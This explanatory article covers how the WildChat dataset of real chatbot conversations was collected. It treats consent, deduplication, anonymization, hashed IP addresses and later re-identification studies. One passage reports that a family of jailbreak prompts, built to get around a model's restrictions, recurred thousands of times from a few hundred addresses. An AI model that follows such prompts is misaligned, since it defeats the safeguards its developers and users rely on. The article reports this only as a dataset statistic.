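# How WildChat was collected: the free GPT chatbot, user consent, anonymization and dataset releases

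## The free chatbot and how its logs became conversations

WildChat is a public collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT. Yuntian Deng, Wenting Zhao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit, and Cornell University collected it by paying to run a free chatbot and asking visitors for permission to publish their chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) described the collection in *WildChat*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference. The release it describes, WildChat-1M, holds about a million conversations from April 9, 2023 to April 30, 2024.

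By 2023 chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, and the companies that ran them held nearly all the records of what those users typed. Outside researchers wanted such records to study how people use chatbots and to train their own chatbots on realistic requests. *(InThe)WildChat*, an undated earlier draft of the WildChat paper by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, lists the datasets they had instead. Alpaca had 52,002 prompts written by a model, and Dolly had 15,011 written by experts, each with a single reply. Open Assistant had 46,283 conversations from crowdsourced volunteers. ShareGPT had 94,145 real chats, but an anonymous user had posted them, and they lacked a suitable licence for sharing. A larger collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from the Chatbot Arena website and a related demo and covered 25 models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes WildChat as better suited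 to research on individual users because LMSYS-Chat-1M has little information beyond the text. Even after both collections were public, *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for searching them, still described chatbot logs as "largely opaque for open research".

### Two chatbots and one budget

The team ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that hosts small public web applications. One sent visitors' messages to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the cheaper model, and the other to GPT-4. Both used OpenAI's API, a paid interface that lets programs send text to a model and receive its replies. Visitors needed no account and gave no name or email address. On its project page, the Allen Institute for AI describes the arrangement as an exchange of free access for chat history.

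Deng based the interface on a GPT-4 chatbot that Yuvraj Sharma, a Hugging Face employee, had put online. It was made with Gradio, a software library for building simple web pages around a model. Deng copied the chatbot on March 21, 2023, according to the change history in Hugging Face's *ChatGPT4Turbo*, a later copy that keeps the original dates. Nine days later, Deng copied this GPT-4 version to make the GPT-3.5 one, according to the history of yuntian-deng's *ChatGPT* (2023). Deng updated both on April 8. The GPT-4 update, preserved as yuntian-deng's *Update app.py*, added a pop-up asking visitors to agree to publication, and the released data begin the next day.

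Offering GPT-4 free to the public was expensive. OpenAI charges by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. On November 6, 2023, it listed the standard GPT-4 at $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. The older prices for GPT-3.5-Turbo were $0.0015 and $0.002, so GPT-4 cost 20 times as much for input and 30 times as much for output. In the earlier draft's data, the average user message was about 206 tokens and the average reply about 398. At those lengths, an opening exchange cost roughly three cents on GPT-4 and a tenth of a cent on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Later exchanges cost more because the app sent the earlier ones again each time.

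The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, according to a footnote in *WildChat* (2024). Over the whole period, about 76% of the conversations used GPT-3.5-Turbo models and 24% used GPT-4 models. On November 6, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo at a third of GPT-4's input price and half its output price, Deng edited the GPT-4 app's code seven times. The budget remained tight, however. A later version of the app, whose code is on Hugging Face, has a notice saying that a failure to respond probably means the team has hit its daily limit with OpenAI, and directing visitors to the GPT-3.5 chatbot. The 76-to-24 split therefore reflects what the team could afford as well as what visitors preferred, and any comparison of the two models' users lacks GPT-4 data for several months in the middle of 2023.

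The replies also differ somewhat from those that ChatGPT's own users would have seen. In the stored code, the app sends the model only the visitor's messages and the model's earlier replies, with no system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company puts before a conversation). AI2's project page suggests that the missing prompt is one reason GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 in WildChat, though it gave its version correctly on ChatGPT's website. Visitors could also open a panel to adjust two settings that control how random the replies are, but in that version of the code the settings took effect only from the second message on.

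### From overlapping records to whole conversations

The chatbot's server stored one record for each turn, meaning one user message and the chatbot's reply, rather than one for each conversation. The records overlapped because of how the API works. OpenAI's *Conversation state* documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". The models retain nothing between requests, so the app has to resend the earlier messages with every new one for the model to follow the conversation. The chatbot's code collects the earlier messages and replies in order, adds the new message and sends the whole list. When it receives the reply, it writes a record containing both the list and the reply.

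A visitor might ask for a cover letter, then a shorter one, then the shorter one in French. Q1, Q2 and Q3 are the requests, and R1, R2 and R3 are the replies.

| Turn | What the app sends to the model | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | Q1, R1 |
| 2 | Q1, R1, Q2 | Q1, R1, Q2, R2 |
| 3 | Q1, R1, Q2, R2, Q3 | Q1, R1, Q2, R2, Q3, R3 |

This three-turn chat left three records. Only the last is complete, and the other two repeat its beginning. Anyone who counted each record as a conversation would count three instead of one and read the request for a cover letter three times. The duplication grows quickly with length, because a chat of *n* turns leaves *n* records, which together contain *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns of text. That is 6 turns for this example and 55 for a ten-turn chat.

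In the earlier draft, the team removed duplicates by checking whether the whole text of a record was also the beginning of another record. If it was, they treated the shorter record as a partial conversation and dropped it. In the example, they would drop the records of turns 1 and 2 and keep the record of turn 3. The rule works only if the text matches exactly, so one of Deng's changes to Sharma's code mattered. By default, Gradio's chat window replaced special characters with HTML symbols, which would have altered the history between one turn and the next. Deng made the app keep the original text.

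Applied to 1,770,353 records, the rule left 697,763 conversations. The team then dropped 15,262 in which the same side spoke twice in a row and 30,353 for which it had not collected the user's agreement. The draft reports 652,139 conversations at the end. (Subtraction gives 652,148, so nine are unaccounted for.)

The rule ignores who was typing, so it can delete a real, complete conversation. Suppose one visitor writes "Hi", gets a stock greeting and leaves, while another writes "Hi", gets the same greeting and goes on to ask about tax. The first visitor's record matches the beginning of the second's word for word, so the rule deletes it. Long chats are fairly safe from this because the models vary their wording, but short ones are not, and more than half of the conversations in the draft had only one turn.

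For the final paper, the team linked two records into one conversation if the history matched and they also came from the same IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet) with the same request headers (technical details that a browser sends with each request). The chat from the visitor who only said "Hi" now stays separate. An IP address can change in the middle of a chat, for instance when a phone moves from home wifi to a mobile network, so the team relaxed the address requirement in these cases to avoid splitting the chat in two. This brings back a little of the risk of joining strangers' chats, though the history must still match.

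A rebuilt conversation can cover unrelated topics. The stored version of the interface has no button for starting a new conversation, and users could type a new question below the last answer. In one example from the draft, a user asks whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then in the next turn asks for the code for a bill-splitting web page. The interface may explain some of the topic-switching that the team reports as a user habit.

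### The counts

*WildChat* links 2,713,695 turns into 1,054,528 conversations. The team reserved 14,743 of these for WildBench, a benchmark that tests models on real users' requests, and released the remaining 1,039,785.

| | Earlier draft | WildChat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 10 to November 9, 2023 | April 9, 2023 to April 30, 2024 |
| Records or turns at the start | 1,770,353 | 2,713,695 |
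| Conversations after linking | 697,763 | 1,054,528 |
| Conversations in the final set | 652,139 | 1,039,785 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.52 | 2.54 |
| Users, estimated from IP addresses | 191,256 | 204,736 |

The final paper gives conflicting values for two of these figures. Its text also gives a total of 1,009,245 conversations, about 30,000 fewer. The higher total is the better one to use because it exactly equals the linked total minus the WildBench conversations. The text also gives an average of 2.52 turns per conversation, while the table gives 2.54. The lower average seems to be left over from the earlier draft, whose 1,646,031 turns across 652,139 conversations work out to 2.52. The draft has a similar inconsistency, with 650,000 conversations in its title and "over 570k" in its conclusion. These differences don't change the picture of the data much, but when citing the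 size of WildChat-1M, it helps to specify which count is being used.

The WildBench conversations seem to have been unusually long. All the linked conversations average 2.57 turns, while the released ones, which exclude the WildBench set, average 2.54. If the team removed nothing else at that step, the WildBench conversations must have averaged around five turns for such a small set to make that difference.

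### Who came

Zhao and colleagues wrote in the draft that most visitors to Hugging Face Spaces, the developers' website that hosted the chatbot, are likely to be developers or people close to the IT industry, which may explain some of the coding questions. Links to the chatbot had also appeared on several subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, so members of those forums may be over-represented. Deng also invited people to the free GPT-4 chatbot in an undated post that said "Please help us reach 1 million conversations!" The post is visible on the profile of Smokez17, a Hugging Face user who had replied to it.

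The conversations look less technical than this account suggests. Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the *Washington Post* sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries by purpose. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, reported their results: 21% creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework help, 17% search and similar inquiries, 15% work or business, and only 7% coding. The sample is small, but large enough to rule out coding as the main use. The users could still be mostly developers, as the team suggested, since programmers may also want stories or help with essays. But the team guessed this from where the chatbot was hosted, and it is a poor guide to what the data contain. Deng and colleagues themselves found more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and a separate cluster of requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

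Anonymity was probably another attraction. The team suspected that people who chose a chatbot without accounts would be more willing to type things they would not write under their own names. The draft's figures are consistent with this: OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter for harmful text, flagged 6.70% of user messages in WildChat, against 0.53% in Open Assistant and 0.16% in ShareGPT. But ShareGPT's users chose which chats to share and were unlikely to pick embarrassing ones, so anonymity can't explain the whole gap. A few heavy users also produced much of this part of the data. One family of "jailbreak" prompts, texts meant to get around a model's restrictions, appeared 3,903 times in the draft's data from just 211 addresses.

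The users in *WildChat* are geographically diverse, with the largest shares in the United States, Russia and China, judging by their IP addresses. The languages reported in the earlier draft are consistent with this. The team detected 66 languages, with 50.73% of turns in English, 18.13% in Chinese and 10.56% in Russian, whereas ShareGPT was 92.35% English.

The chatbot had no accounts, so the team estimated the number of users from unique IP addresses and arrived at 204,736. This estimate could be too low, because a family or an office behind one address counts as a single user, or too high, because one person who connects from home, from work and by phone may count as three. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who tried to follow individuals through a later WildChat release in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, warn that addresses identify people imprecisely. Between the draft and the final paper, the number of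 conversations grew by about 59% while the estimated number of users grew by only 7%, which raised the average from 3.4 conversations per address to 5.1. Regular visitors returning over the winter would produce that pattern, but a change in how the team cleaned or counted the data might too.

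## What users agreed to

Before visitors could type anything, they had to agree twice to the team's use of their chats. The page opened with the chat window hidden and a panel headed "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing". Visitors clicked an "I Agree" button under the terms, which brought up a browser pop-up with a single sentence: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." In the version of the app whose code is on Hugging Face, clicking OK opens the chat window and clicking Cancel leaves it hidden.

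The terms on the panel had four parts:

| Part | What the visitor accepted |
|---|---|
| Collection | The team may collect the visitor's messages, the model's replies and technical details such as browser type, operating system and IP address. |
| Use | The team may use the data for research, for security, to improve its services and to develop new products, "including commercial applications". |
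| Sharing and publication | The team may publish the data, including the technical details, share it with third parties, or use it for analysis and reporting. |
| Retention | The team may keep the data "for as long as necessary". |

This wording comes from a later version of the GPT-4 app, but earlier visitors probably saw the same text. Zhao and colleagues listed the same four parts in their draft. The code of the GPT-3.5 chatbot, which produced most of WildChat-1M, did not change between April 8, 2023 and August 7, 2024, according to yuntian-deng's edit history.

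*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026), a study of the stories people asked the chatbot to write, describes users as agreeing to public release for research, but the terms they accepted also allowed commercial use. The retention clause sets no real limit because it doesn't specify what the data must be necessary for.

The terms also did not promise anonymity. The abstract of *WildChat* describes users as opting in to the anonymous collection of their chats and request headers, but nothing on the panel committed the team to removing names or disguising IP addresses. Read literally, the terms let the team publish a visitor's actual IP address. The team instead released a coded version of the address and an approximate location.

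### Chats without recorded agreement

Zhao and colleagues dropped 30,353 conversations, about 4% of those they had rebuilt, from the earlier draft for lack of agreement. The draft does not explain how people came to chat without agreeing, but the team may have dropped everything from before the two-step process was in place. Deng set up the GPT-3.5 chatbot about ten days before the released data begin, and conversations in the draft's final set arrived at an average of about 3,050 a day, so 30,353 is almost exactly ten days' worth. The final paper's data start after that point, which would explain why *WildChat* does not describe dropping any conversations for lack of agreement.

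The stored code has no other obvious way to tell which users agreed. The app's record of each turn has no entry for the click on "I Agree" or "OK". The evidence of consent is therefore the page's design, because people who used the chatbot through the page must have clicked both buttons. That is reasonable evidence for the users as a group, but it would help less in a dispute with one person, since the record doesn't show when that person agreed or to which version of the terms.

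Even so, WildChat has a stronger basis in consent than ShareGPT, a collection posted by an anonymous user. ShareGPT's users chose to share particular conversations, but they had not agreed to have them gathered into a dataset. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) preferred WildChat partly for this reason in *Trust No Bot*, a study of the personal details people give to chatbots. However, ShareGPT's users could read a conversation before deciding whether to share it, while WildChat's users had to give permission for everything in advance.

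### How much users understood

The WildChat team argues that users explicitly opted in twice and that AI2 carried out a legal review. In an earlier version of the app, clicking "I Agree" opened the chat straight away, as the edit preserved under yuntian-deng shows. The second step added a one-sentence pop-up about publication, which is harder to miss than long terms that many people click past without reading. Gupta and colleagues call the pop-up the clearer of the two steps.

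Courts have also tended to accept clicks of this kind as valid agreement to companies' terms, according to *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?*, an undated explainer from Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data. Such an agreement can be enforceable even if the person who clicked had little idea what would follow. But the explainer says that these arrangements "largely fail to protect user data".

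Gupta and colleagues wonder how many users read the agreement or fully understood its implications. The panel and the pop-up in the stored code are only in English, while about half the turns in the earlier draft were in other languages. Surely not everyone who wrote in another language could also read English well. The app also did not ask for visitors' ages, and homework help was one of the most common uses in the *Washington Post*'s sample, so some of the people who clicked "I Agree" were probably children.

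The word "published" is also vague. The team put whole conversations online for others to download and search, but a visitor might have expected a few anonymous quotations in an academic article. Mireshghallah and colleagues add that the data can't show whether users thought they were addressing the chat tool, the model, OpenAI, the researchers or some mixture of these. A person who believed they were just using ChatGPT may not have thought about the researchers at all.

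What people typed is also some evidence of whether they understood the terms. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number in the conversations they examined, along with access tokens for services such as Telegram, which work much like passwords. Few people would paste either if they had publication in mind. But these could be momentary lapses by users who understood the terms, and Mireshghallah and colleagues leave open whether people knowingly traded privacy for access. Nobody surveyed the chatbot's users, so the share who understood is unknown.

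### A free chatbot in exchange

In return for their agreement, users got free access to a chatbot, which was especially valuable for the expensive GPT-4 version. Use was voluntary, and people accept similar terms from free websites every day. Some users may have preferred this chatbot to OpenAI's own. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that people could have used it to mask their activity, making OpenAI less likely to ban their own IP addresses.

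Other users may have had less choice. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some may have had low incomes or lived in countries where ChatGPT is banned. Refusing the terms could have left them without a comparable chatbot. These users can't be counted, because the WildChat team collected no information about income, and a country estimated from an IP address is weak evidence of what else a person could use.

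Users also had to accept the terms in full, as the panel contained an instruction not to use the app if they disagreed. According to Hugging Face's *Privacy* (2023), the company's own chatbot, HuggingChat, might share conversations with the developers of its models by default, but users could turn this off and keep chatting, and they could delete any past conversation. HuggingChat therefore gave users more control afterwards, although WildChat was better at asking them first. A private option would have made little sense for the WildChat team, since it was paying for the chatbot to collect conversations it could publish.

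Most visitors, then, seem to have made the exchange voluntarily. Consent is harder to establish for people who never saw the terms, and for things users could not have foreseen when they accepted them.

### A colleague's email

If an employee who has clicked both buttons pastes in a colleague's email and asks the chatbot to draft a reply, the colleague hasn't agreed to anything and probably doesn't know the chatbot exists. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many cases like this, including private emails and text messages, often about work or money, that users had copied in word for word. In one, a user tells a colleague that a named third person has accepted 1.75 instead of 2.00, apparently in a negotiation. In another, a teacher supplies a student's score and background for a recommendation letter.

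The consent terms refer throughout to "your data" and never ask visitors to confirm that they have permission to share what other people wrote. Even if they did, most users would probably click past the question. Removing names reduces the harm, but people who know the deal or the student might still recognise them from the details.

The same problem is harder to detect in fiction. Users asked for many sexually explicit stories, and Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that it is very difficult to know whether the names in them belong to real people the user knows. A classmate or former partner who appears in such a story has a much stronger reason to object than the user who requested it, but is much less likely to find out about it.

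The two-step consent process therefore supports publishing what users wrote about themselves. To justify publishing what they disclosed about other people, the team has to rely on the removal of personal details and the value of the research.

### An intimate message months later

The stored code doesn't record past agreement, so the panel and pop-up come back each time the page loads. A regular visitor who first accepted the terms in April to get help with a spreadsheet would have accepted them dozens of times by September, when they typed something intimate about a marriage.

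Showing the box on every visit keeps the agreement recent, but users may not think about it more carefully, because people learn to dismiss a box they see every time. The box also appears before the conversation begins, when users don't yet know what they will disclose. The stored code contains no reminder about publication after they start typing.

This is common in the data. Gupta and colleagues found people who asked for versions of the same story over and over, sometimes for months. In the English-language fiction, 2% of users produced more than 80% of the conversations. Such users face a risk that occasional visitors don't, because a reader can use the coded IP address to link many of their chats, each of which might reveal little by itself. The terms mentioned publishing technical details, but only an unusually careful reader would have worked out that these could link a question about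 a spreadsheet to a confession made months later.

Mireshghallah and colleagues recommend warnings that respond to what the user is typing. A program on the user's device could detect a phone number or a sensitive kind of request and show a warning before the message leaves the device. Users would then decide whether to send it knowing what is at stake. The warnings would also change the data, since some people would delete the message and others would leave. That would be a drawback for a project meant to capture natural behaviour, though a modest one if the warnings were rare.

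### Using the data despite the doubts

Gupta and colleagues went ahead with their study because users had explicitly consented and because the researchers do not trust AI companies, which hold most records of how people use chatbots, to describe those records fully. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention erotic content, which is common in WildChat. The researchers weighed the risks against the benefits, as research ethics guidelines advise, and judged that the risks to users had been sufficiently reduced, though they accepted that some might remain.

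The argument about public knowledge is persuasive, because without open collections outsiders have little to check the companies' accounts against. The argument from consent is weaker, because the same researchers question how many users understood the terms. They also did not seek approval from their university's ethics board, because the data was already public. If later researchers generally reason this way, only those who want to run a study will examine whether users agreed to that kind of study.

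### Changing one's mind

The terms do not name a researcher, give a contact address or offer a way to withdraw. In the earlier draft, Zhao and colleagues describe a way to report any conversation that someone finds "concerning", but they intended it for harmful material that their automatic filters had missed. Ai2's project page has no removal procedure. The papers do not make clear whether users can have a conversation removed, or whether anyone has asked.

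Asking for a chat to be removed is awkward because WildChat users had no accounts. A HuggingChat user could log in and delete a conversation. A WildChat user would have to find the chat in the published data and persuade the team that they wrote it, and an IP address would be weak proof. The team could remove chats without asking for proof, but might then delete other people's.

The WildChat team can change the data after publication. Mireshghallah and colleagues notified the team of the sensitive examples they had found, and the team then took steps to remove the additional information, according to Gupta and colleagues. But correcting the original does not change copies that other people have already made. Gupta and colleagues republished the 195,271 conversations they identified as fiction, more than a quarter of them sexually explicit, and built a website for exploring the data. The WildChat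 team had also trained its own model, WildLlama, on conversations up to July 16, 2023, and deleting a conversation from the dataset would not undo that training.

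## Removing personal details, and what remained

Users could not easily withdraw a chat after publication, so their privacy depended mainly on what the team removed beforehand. The team deleted names and contact details from the text and replaced each IP address with a code. Neither step makes the data strictly anonymous.

Deleting a name removes a direct link to a person but leaves everything else they wrote. Replacing an identifier with a code hides who the person is but still shows which records belong together. European data protection law calls this pseudonymisation. The EDPB (2025), the board of the European Union's data protection authorities, explains that reconnecting such data to a person takes extra information, "like a lookup table or a secret key". Anonymity is a much higher standard. According to *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by staff at the US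 Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, data is anonymous only when nobody can ever connect it back to a person.

### The clean-up

In the earlier draft, Zhao and colleagues describe a "best effort" to remove personal details with Microsoft Presidio, a free toolkit for finding and masking them. The final paper, *WildChat*, describes a fuller process that used Presidio as the framework and added spaCy, a language tool, to recognise names, along with the team's own rules. The team looked for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. The paper lists ten languages: English, Chinese, Russian, French, Spanish, German, Portuguese, Italian, Japanese and Korean.

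Presidio combines two ways of finding personal details, according to *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on a rival method. Pattern rules find text with a fixed format, such as email addresses. Names have no fixed format, so a tool like spaCy uses the surrounding words to determine whether "Rose" is a person or a flower. Presidio also checks for nearby phrases such as "call me on" and gives each match a confidence score. Pattern rules can miss a phone number with odd spacing, and name recognition can fail on typos or unusual names.

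The ten languages cover most of the data, but the team detected 68 in total. Arabic and Turkish are not on the list, although they were among the ten most common languages in the earlier draft. The team may have covered more languages than it named. *ShareChat* (2025), a later collection of chatbot conversations, was stricter. It dropped conversations that were mostly in languages its tools did not cover, and it used an AI model to search the cleaned text for remaining personal details. The WildChat team reports no such check.

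The team wanted to keep some of the information in IP addresses, so it looked up each one in GeoLite2, a free database that estimates where an address is, and recorded the country and state. It then hashed the address, using a mathematical function to turn it into a fixed, random-looking string. From the request headers, the team released only the browser details and accepted languages.

The earlier draft does not mention releasing hashed IP addresses or countries, which Mireshghallah and colleagues say came with a newer version of the dataset. The team seems to have cleaned the text more thoroughly over time while publishing more about where each chat came from.

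### Three chats from one address

A code hides the address, but anyone can see when the same code comes up again. Suppose the release contained these three chats, all invented:

| Month | Hashed address | Browser and languages | State | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 7c1e… | Firefox on Linux; Welsh, English | Vermont | A cover letter for a job as a veterinary nurse |
| July | 7c1e… | Firefox on Linux; Welsh, English | Vermont | Programme notes for a handbell choir's concert |
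| October | 7c1e… | Firefox on Linux; Welsh, English | Vermont | Advice on telling an employer about a drinking problem |

None of these chats contains a name, so a name detector would find nothing to remove. Together they describe a Welsh-speaking veterinary nurse in Vermont with a connection to a handbell choir, and probably only one person fits that description. Someone might learn the nurse's name from a photo of the choir in a local newspaper, and could then connect it to the October chat too.

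The header strengthens the link, because an unusual language setting can pick out one person in a household that shares an address. It may also help when the address changes, since the WildChat team found that headers are usually tied to the device and rarely change. A common combination, such as Chrome on Windows in US English, would help much less.

Identifying someone from such a profile used to take skill and patience, but AI agents can now help. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on search histories that the internet company AOL had released with names removed. The researchers excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of these, an agent with web access named a specific person whose identity the researchers could confirm from public evidence.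 Because they had picked histories that looked traceable, this one-in-four rate does not apply to ordinary users. But WildChat's heaviest users left records at least as long as these histories, which each had more than 200 searches. In the English-language fiction alone, the top 2% of users averaged several hundred conversations each.

### Is tracing feasible?

The WildChat team's statements about this risk are hard to reconcile. In the ethics section of *WildChat*, the team writes that releasing only hashed addresses and state-level locations makes it "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". Earlier in the paper, the team acknowledges that researchers could use the hashed addresses and headers to link conversations from the same user, though it does not provide those links.

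Both claims could be true, since linking chats to each other is different from linking them to a name. But linking the chats makes it much easier to find the name, as with the choir. The draft was more cautious, calling it "hard" to trace a conversation because the chatbot had no accounts. The team changed this to "not feasible" in the paper that introduced the hashed addresses and locations, which make tracing easier than it would be from the text alone. "Difficult for most users" would have been more accurate.

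### Why hashing is not enough

Someone can also recover an IP address from its hash by guessing. A good hash function is hard to reverse, but anyone can compute it, and the same input always gives the same result. Someone who suspects a particular address can hash it and look for the result in the data, or they can try every possible address. The FTC points out that this kind of guessing works on IP addresses, phone numbers and US Social Security numbers because there are relatively few of each. It says reversing the hash of a Social Security number takes seconds. There are about a billion possible nine-digit numbers and about 4.3 billion (2³²) IP addresses of the older, still common kind, so searching those addresses is not much harder. Newer IP addresses are far too numerous to try them all.

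The usual protection is to mix in a secret value before hashing, so that outsiders who don't know it get the wrong codes when they hash guessed addresses. The WildChat paper does not state whether the team did this. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), a study of whether people's wording identifies them, names the hash function as SHA-256, a public standard, but doesn't mention a secret value either, so it is unclear whether an outsider could recover the addresses. An internet provider, an employer or a website with its own logs might be able to match a recovered address to a name.

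A secret value would not prevent linking, because each address would still get the same code every time. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers through their phones' MAC addresses. Nomi had hashed the addresses, but the FTC said in its complaint that the result was "still a persistent unique identifier". The WildChat team could have limited linking by changing the codes regularly, for example every month, but researchers would then have lost the long histories that make the data useful for studying individual users.

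Some researchers treat the hash as sufficient to anonymize the data. Patel and colleagues write that it ensures their study involves no personally identifiable information, and they describe the data as anonymized in explaining why they needed no ethics approval. They overlook any personal details in the text people typed.

### What a second detector found

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much personal information remained after the first clean-up. They drew 5,000 English conversations at random, taking only one per hashed address so that heavy users would not dominate the sample. They left out very short conversations and those that began with the same 20 characters as another.

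The researchers ran this sample through a commercial detector from Microsoft's Azure service, which looks for more than 20 types of personal detail. They also had GPT-4 label what each user was trying to do and whether the conversation involved a sensitive topic, such as health, sex or money. They checked some of GPT-4's labels by hand and found close to nine in ten correct.

Azure detected PII in over 70% of the queries, although the WildChat team had already cleaned them once. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic that is not PII, such as sexual preferences or drug use. The researchers also found PII where they had not expected it, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. People probably paste in whole letters and documents for translation, including names. But both figures are below the rate for the whole sample, so these tasks are not unusually likely to contain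 PII.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how many users had their identities exposed. Most of what Azure found was the names of people and organisations, and a request for a story about Sherlock Holmes or a question about Microsoft's share price counts the same as a request that names a neighbour. The detector also mistook pieces of computer code for web addresses and organisations. None of the "international bank account numbers" it found were real. Most were access tokens for online services, which the researchers kept in the count because they are also sensitive.

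Azure found relatively few email, street and IP addresses, but these are stronger evidence of exposure than the more common categories. When the researchers inspected them, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. They concluded that Presidio often misses details that are not neatly formatted.

The detector also missed much that could embarrass someone. It found PII in at most a minority of conversations on topics such as hobbies and fandom. A person who asks how much cannabis to put in milk reveals a habit but gives no detail that Azure would recognise as PII, so even a perfect PII detector would leave the question in the data.

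### The second clean-up and later tests

Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the WildChat team's second clean-up, prompted by these findings, covered the whole dataset or only the examples the team had been shown. The difference is large, because the 5,000 conversations are about half a percent of WildChat-1M.

Later studies have not repeated the 70% measurement on the cleaned data. However, *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) counts 237 places, 152 names and 143 affiliations among the personal details in a WildChat sample, but only two email addresses and two phone numbers. Pattern rules may have caught most of the contact details while name recognition worked less well. People may also mention names and places far more often than contact details.

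*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) searched 40,000 turns from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for disclosures users made about themselves. Strict filtering left only 166, so the number is weak evidence of how common such disclosures are. But the set includes messages in which a recent PII detector found nothing.

An AI model can also infer personal details that users never state. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves directly, then asked a model to infer personal details from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, which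 would matter most for the country score. WildChat already publishes users' estimated countries, so the gender result is more relevant to it. The model's mistakes could also do harm. It classified half the women as men, largely because it associated technical topics with men.

### Linking chats without the codes

Withdrawing the hashed addresses would make linking harder, but some chats could still be linked by their wording. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on WildChat-4.8M, the later release. They treated each combination of hashed address, browser details and accepted languages as one user, which left 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users after filtering. They hid the identities behind the most recent quarter of the conversations and tried to match each one to earlier chats by its text alone. They converted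 the chats into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looked for the closest match.

The method correctly linked at least one chat for up to about 10% of the users who also appeared in the earlier data, compared with at most 1% for random guessing. In one case, with more than 40,000 candidates, it matched two chats written five months apart. Software that replaced names with placeholders and smoothed out quirks such as emoji and catchphrases made little difference.

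But at that setting, the method also wrongly matched about 10% of the users who had no earlier chats. With 1,000 returning users and 1,000 new ones, it would correctly link roughly 100 returning users and wrongly match roughly 100 new users to someone else. An outsider without the hashed addresses could not easily tell the correct matches from the wrong ones. The test linked chats only to other chats, not to real names.

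Patel and colleagues report a much higher success rate, but on an easier task. They took 20 opening messages from each of 1,034 hashed addresses in WildChat-1M and trained a program to identify who had written which. Its first guess was right 64.2% of the time, against about 0.1% by chance. The task was easier because the true writer was always among the candidates and everyone included was a fairly heavy user. They also don't describe removing near-identical messages. Some WildChat users asked for the same story repeatedly, so the program may often have been matching repeated requests rather than personal style. When the writer might be missing from the candidates, the program wrongly accepted strangers and wrongly rejected real matches about 42% of the time each, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

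### Addresses and people

All these studies use a hashed address, with or without the headers, as a stand-in for a person. In their study of English-language fiction, Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for people who used several addresses. They assigned two addresses in the same state to one user if the addresses had sent very similar messages of more than 30 characters. This reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users, a drop of 22%. The result also suggests that switching networks gives a heavy user limited protection, because a repeated request can link the addresses again.

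Merging can also miscount users. It could treat two strangers in California who paste in the same jailbreak prompt from Reddit as one user, a kind of false match that Gupta and colleagues warn about. It also can't distinguish family members who share an address. Hicke and Tomlinson filtered out addresses that appeared to be shared for this reason. The true number of people behind the fiction could be higher or lower than 10,082.

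Fiction makes up 34% of the English conversations in WildChat-1M, but its share fell to 7.1% when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per estimated user.

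## The releases and their licences

The fiction figures come from WildChat-1M. The team has released several versions of WildChat, and a study of another version could give quite different results.

| Version | Conversations | Public edition without toxic conversations | Last conversations from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conference abstract | about 570,000 | promised | not stated |
| Earlier draft | 652,139 | planned | November 9, 2023 |
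| WildChat-1M (2024) | 1,039,785 | 837,989 | April 30, 2024 |
| WildChat-4.8M (2025) | about 4.8 million | 3,199,860 | July 31, 2025 |

Zhao and colleagues describe 570,000 conversations in the abstract still on the conference's website, which explains the "over 570k" in the later draft's conclusion. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2026 that collection was continuing, so more releases may follow.

Papers also give different start dates for the collection. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who compared WildChat-4.8M with Bing Copilot conversations, date the first chats to March 9, 2023. *WildChat* gives April 9, which is almost certainly right, because the chatbot did not yet exist in early March.

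The most recent version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked for removal, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people develop stories with the chatbot. The study's own data will need "rehydration", meaning that anyone who downloads it must fetch the conversations from the official WildChat dataset. New users of the study's data therefore can't fetch conversations that the WildChat team has deleted.

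### Two editions

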